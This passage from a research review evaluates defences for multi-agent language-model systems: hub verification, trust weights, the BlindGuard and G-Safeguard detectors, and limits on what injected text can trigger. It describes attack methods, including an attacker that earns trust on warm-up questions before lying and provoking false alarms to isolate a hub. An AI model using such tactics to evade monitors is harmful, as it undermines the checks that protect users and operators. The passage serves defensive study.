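|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 79%; 16,000 | 88%; 23,200 | 89%; 49,600 |
| AutoGen (densely connected) | 97%; 30,000 | 93%; 30,100 | 100%; 77,800 |
| LangGraph (star) | 58%; 14,400 | 86%; 38,300 | 85%; 37,900 |

In AutoGen, Balanced had the same overhead as Speed, which suggests that few or no statements came from an agent that counted as a hub. In LangGraph, it had the same overhead as Strict, probably because nearly every uncertain statement came from a hub. Verifying at the hub clearly helped there, but restricting verification to hubs did not reduce the overhead. Balanced achieved the intended compromise only in MetaGPT, where it did slightly worse than Speed under attacks framed as urgent security fixes (93% against 98%). Xie and colleagues did not compare hubs with the same number of randomly chosen agents, so their results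 cannot show that hubs are the best place to verify.

The response to a detected error mattered more than the choice of setting. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking and rewriting, only 3% of outputs escaped infection, compared with 2% with no defence. Another safeguard, AGrail, checked every message and replaced unsafe ones entirely. It kept 79% of outputs free of infection, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both uninfected and usable.

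The layer also reduced how far errors spread among the agents. In LangGraph, final coverage fell from 80% without the layer to 18% with Speed and 4% with Strict. The adoption rate in the fitted contagion model fell from 0.42 to 0.07 with Speed and 0.04 with Strict. The error should still have multiplied at these lower rates, according to the model's growth condition, but the runs ended long before it could reach most agents.

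### What builds up before a late correction

The later a check catches an error, the more there is to repair. Xie and colleagues measured this by intervening at different steps of a workflow and counting the "polluted rounds", the amount of faulty context that agents had produced by then.

| Step of the intervention | Agent that received it | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
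| 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The count can only rise while an error remains in circulation, so it would rise even if every correction worked immediately. The increase therefore doesn't establish their interpretation that errors become more resistant to correction. Testing that would require measuring how often a correction succeeds at each step, with the correction given to the same agent each time. The count is still a useful estimate of how much text somebody would have to review afterwards. In the bus pipeline, sending the writer a correct range before it starts adds no work, while sending the same correction after the review means rewriting the draft and repeating the review.

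### Reducing trust in suspect agents

A system can estimate which agents are unreliable and reduce their influence, instead of checking messages at fixed positions. Abedini and colleagues gave each agent a trust weight based on how it answered questions to which the system's owner knew the correct answers. They showed this weight beside each of the agent's messages and prompted the agents reading them to follow trusted colleagues over a simple majority.

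In the warm-up version, agents first answered ten such questions, and each agent's weight was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. These weights then stayed fixed. In the sparse version, every agent started with a weight of 0.5, and the owner updated the weights on a random 20% of the real questions. The table averages attack success over five language models.

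| Defence | Attacker that always lies | Attacker that answers the warm-up correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – |
| Sparse updates | 12% | – |
| Warm-up, then fixed | 7% | 73% |
| Warm-up, then sparse updates | – | 22% |

Fixed weights were the best defence against the simple attacker but much worse than no defence against the attacker that first earned trust. Continuing to update the weights brought the average back only to the level of an undefended system facing the simple attacker. The attacker in the second column represents a worst case because it knew which questions were in the warm-up. However, any attacker that behaves well until an important question comes up would exploit the same weakness.

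The results suggest that trust weights help against a hub attacker, although in the opinion model such an attacker's influence doesn't depend on attention weights. With GPT-5 mini, both versions reduced average success across the three attacker positions from 19% to 2%, so even if every success came from the hub, the rate there was below 8%. Besides reducing the attacker's share of a worker's attention, a low trust score evidently leads the worker to rely on its own answer, which lowers its peer pull.

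The method also needs questions that resemble the real work and have known answers. A town could test its range researcher on buses with published ranges, but testing a planner this way would be harder.

### Detecting and isolating agents

Other defences identify suspect agents from their messages. G-Safeguard trains a graph neural network on attacked systems in which the malicious agents are labelled, then cuts the links of agents that the network flags. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not need labelled attacks. Its detector turns each agent's response into a list of numbers and combines it with the averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole system. Training uses only normal runs, some of them distorted with random noise to stand in for attacks. In use, the detector flags the agents that differ most from the rest.

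In a star of GPT-4o-mini agents with three attackers, prompt attacks succeeded 50% of the time on commonsense questions after three rounds. BlindGuard reduced this to 22% and G-Safeguard to 19%. G-Safeguard's labelled training data helped less when the attack changed. When Miao and colleagues tested detectors trained on prompt attacks against false memories, G-Safeguard ranked an attacker as more suspicious than a harmless agent 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. Guessing would give 50%.

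Both detectors look for attackers, whereas INFA-GUARD also looks for agents that the attackers have infected. This distinction is especially important for a hub such as a supervisor, which needs to be corrected rather than removed if it is infected, because removing it would stop the whole system.

#### When the flagged agent is a harmless hub

Isolating an agent disrupts the pipeline much more at some positions than at others. In the star version of the bus pipeline, cutting off a harmless worker removes two of the ten arrows and loses that agent's contribution, while cutting off the planner removes all ten, so no agent can communicate with any other. In the original pipeline, a false alarm about the writer removes four of the seven arrows and leaves the reviewer with nothing to review. An attacker might provoke such an alarm.

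BlindGuard scores agents by how much they differ from one another, which could make these mistakes more likely in systems with specialised roles. A planner that assigns work writes differently from researchers who report figures, so it may look unusual without being malicious. Training the detector on normal runs of the same pipeline might reduce this problem without eliminating it.

False alarms were also less of a problem in the experiments than they would be in practice, because the detector always flagged three agents, exactly the number of attackers. The same rule would isolate three harmless agents in every run without an attack. Detection scores don't measure the full harm of false alarms either, because they count a false alarm about a hub the same as one about a worker. At a hub, it would be safer to hold back a single message and verify it, as the claim-tracking layer does, and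 to isolate the agent only if a substitute is ready.

### Limiting what untrusted data can trigger

A developer can also limit what an undetected injection can do. The bus pipeline could let text from a web page supply a figure for the briefing but never start the publishing tool. To enforce such a rule, the system has to track where text came from as agents rewrite it. Otherwise an instruction from a web page could appear in the writer's draft as if it were the writer's own, just as outsiders' text in Google's repository could gain authority when a trusted account posted it.

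These limits should be placed on the agent that can act, however central it is. They don't protect against a wrong figure of 420 kilometres, because the rule permits supplying a figure.

*Multi-CaMeL* (2026), a defence of this kind, held the attack success rate to 0% on one benchmark and lowered task success by 3.2 percentage points on another. Because the figures come from different benchmarks, they don't show how much stopping a given set of attacks lowered task success.

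In Paul and Nandy's financial system, four defences reduced average attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The remaining risk grows with the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 58% chance of at least one success. An agent that reads outside content all day would therefore still need a limit on what that content can make other agents do.
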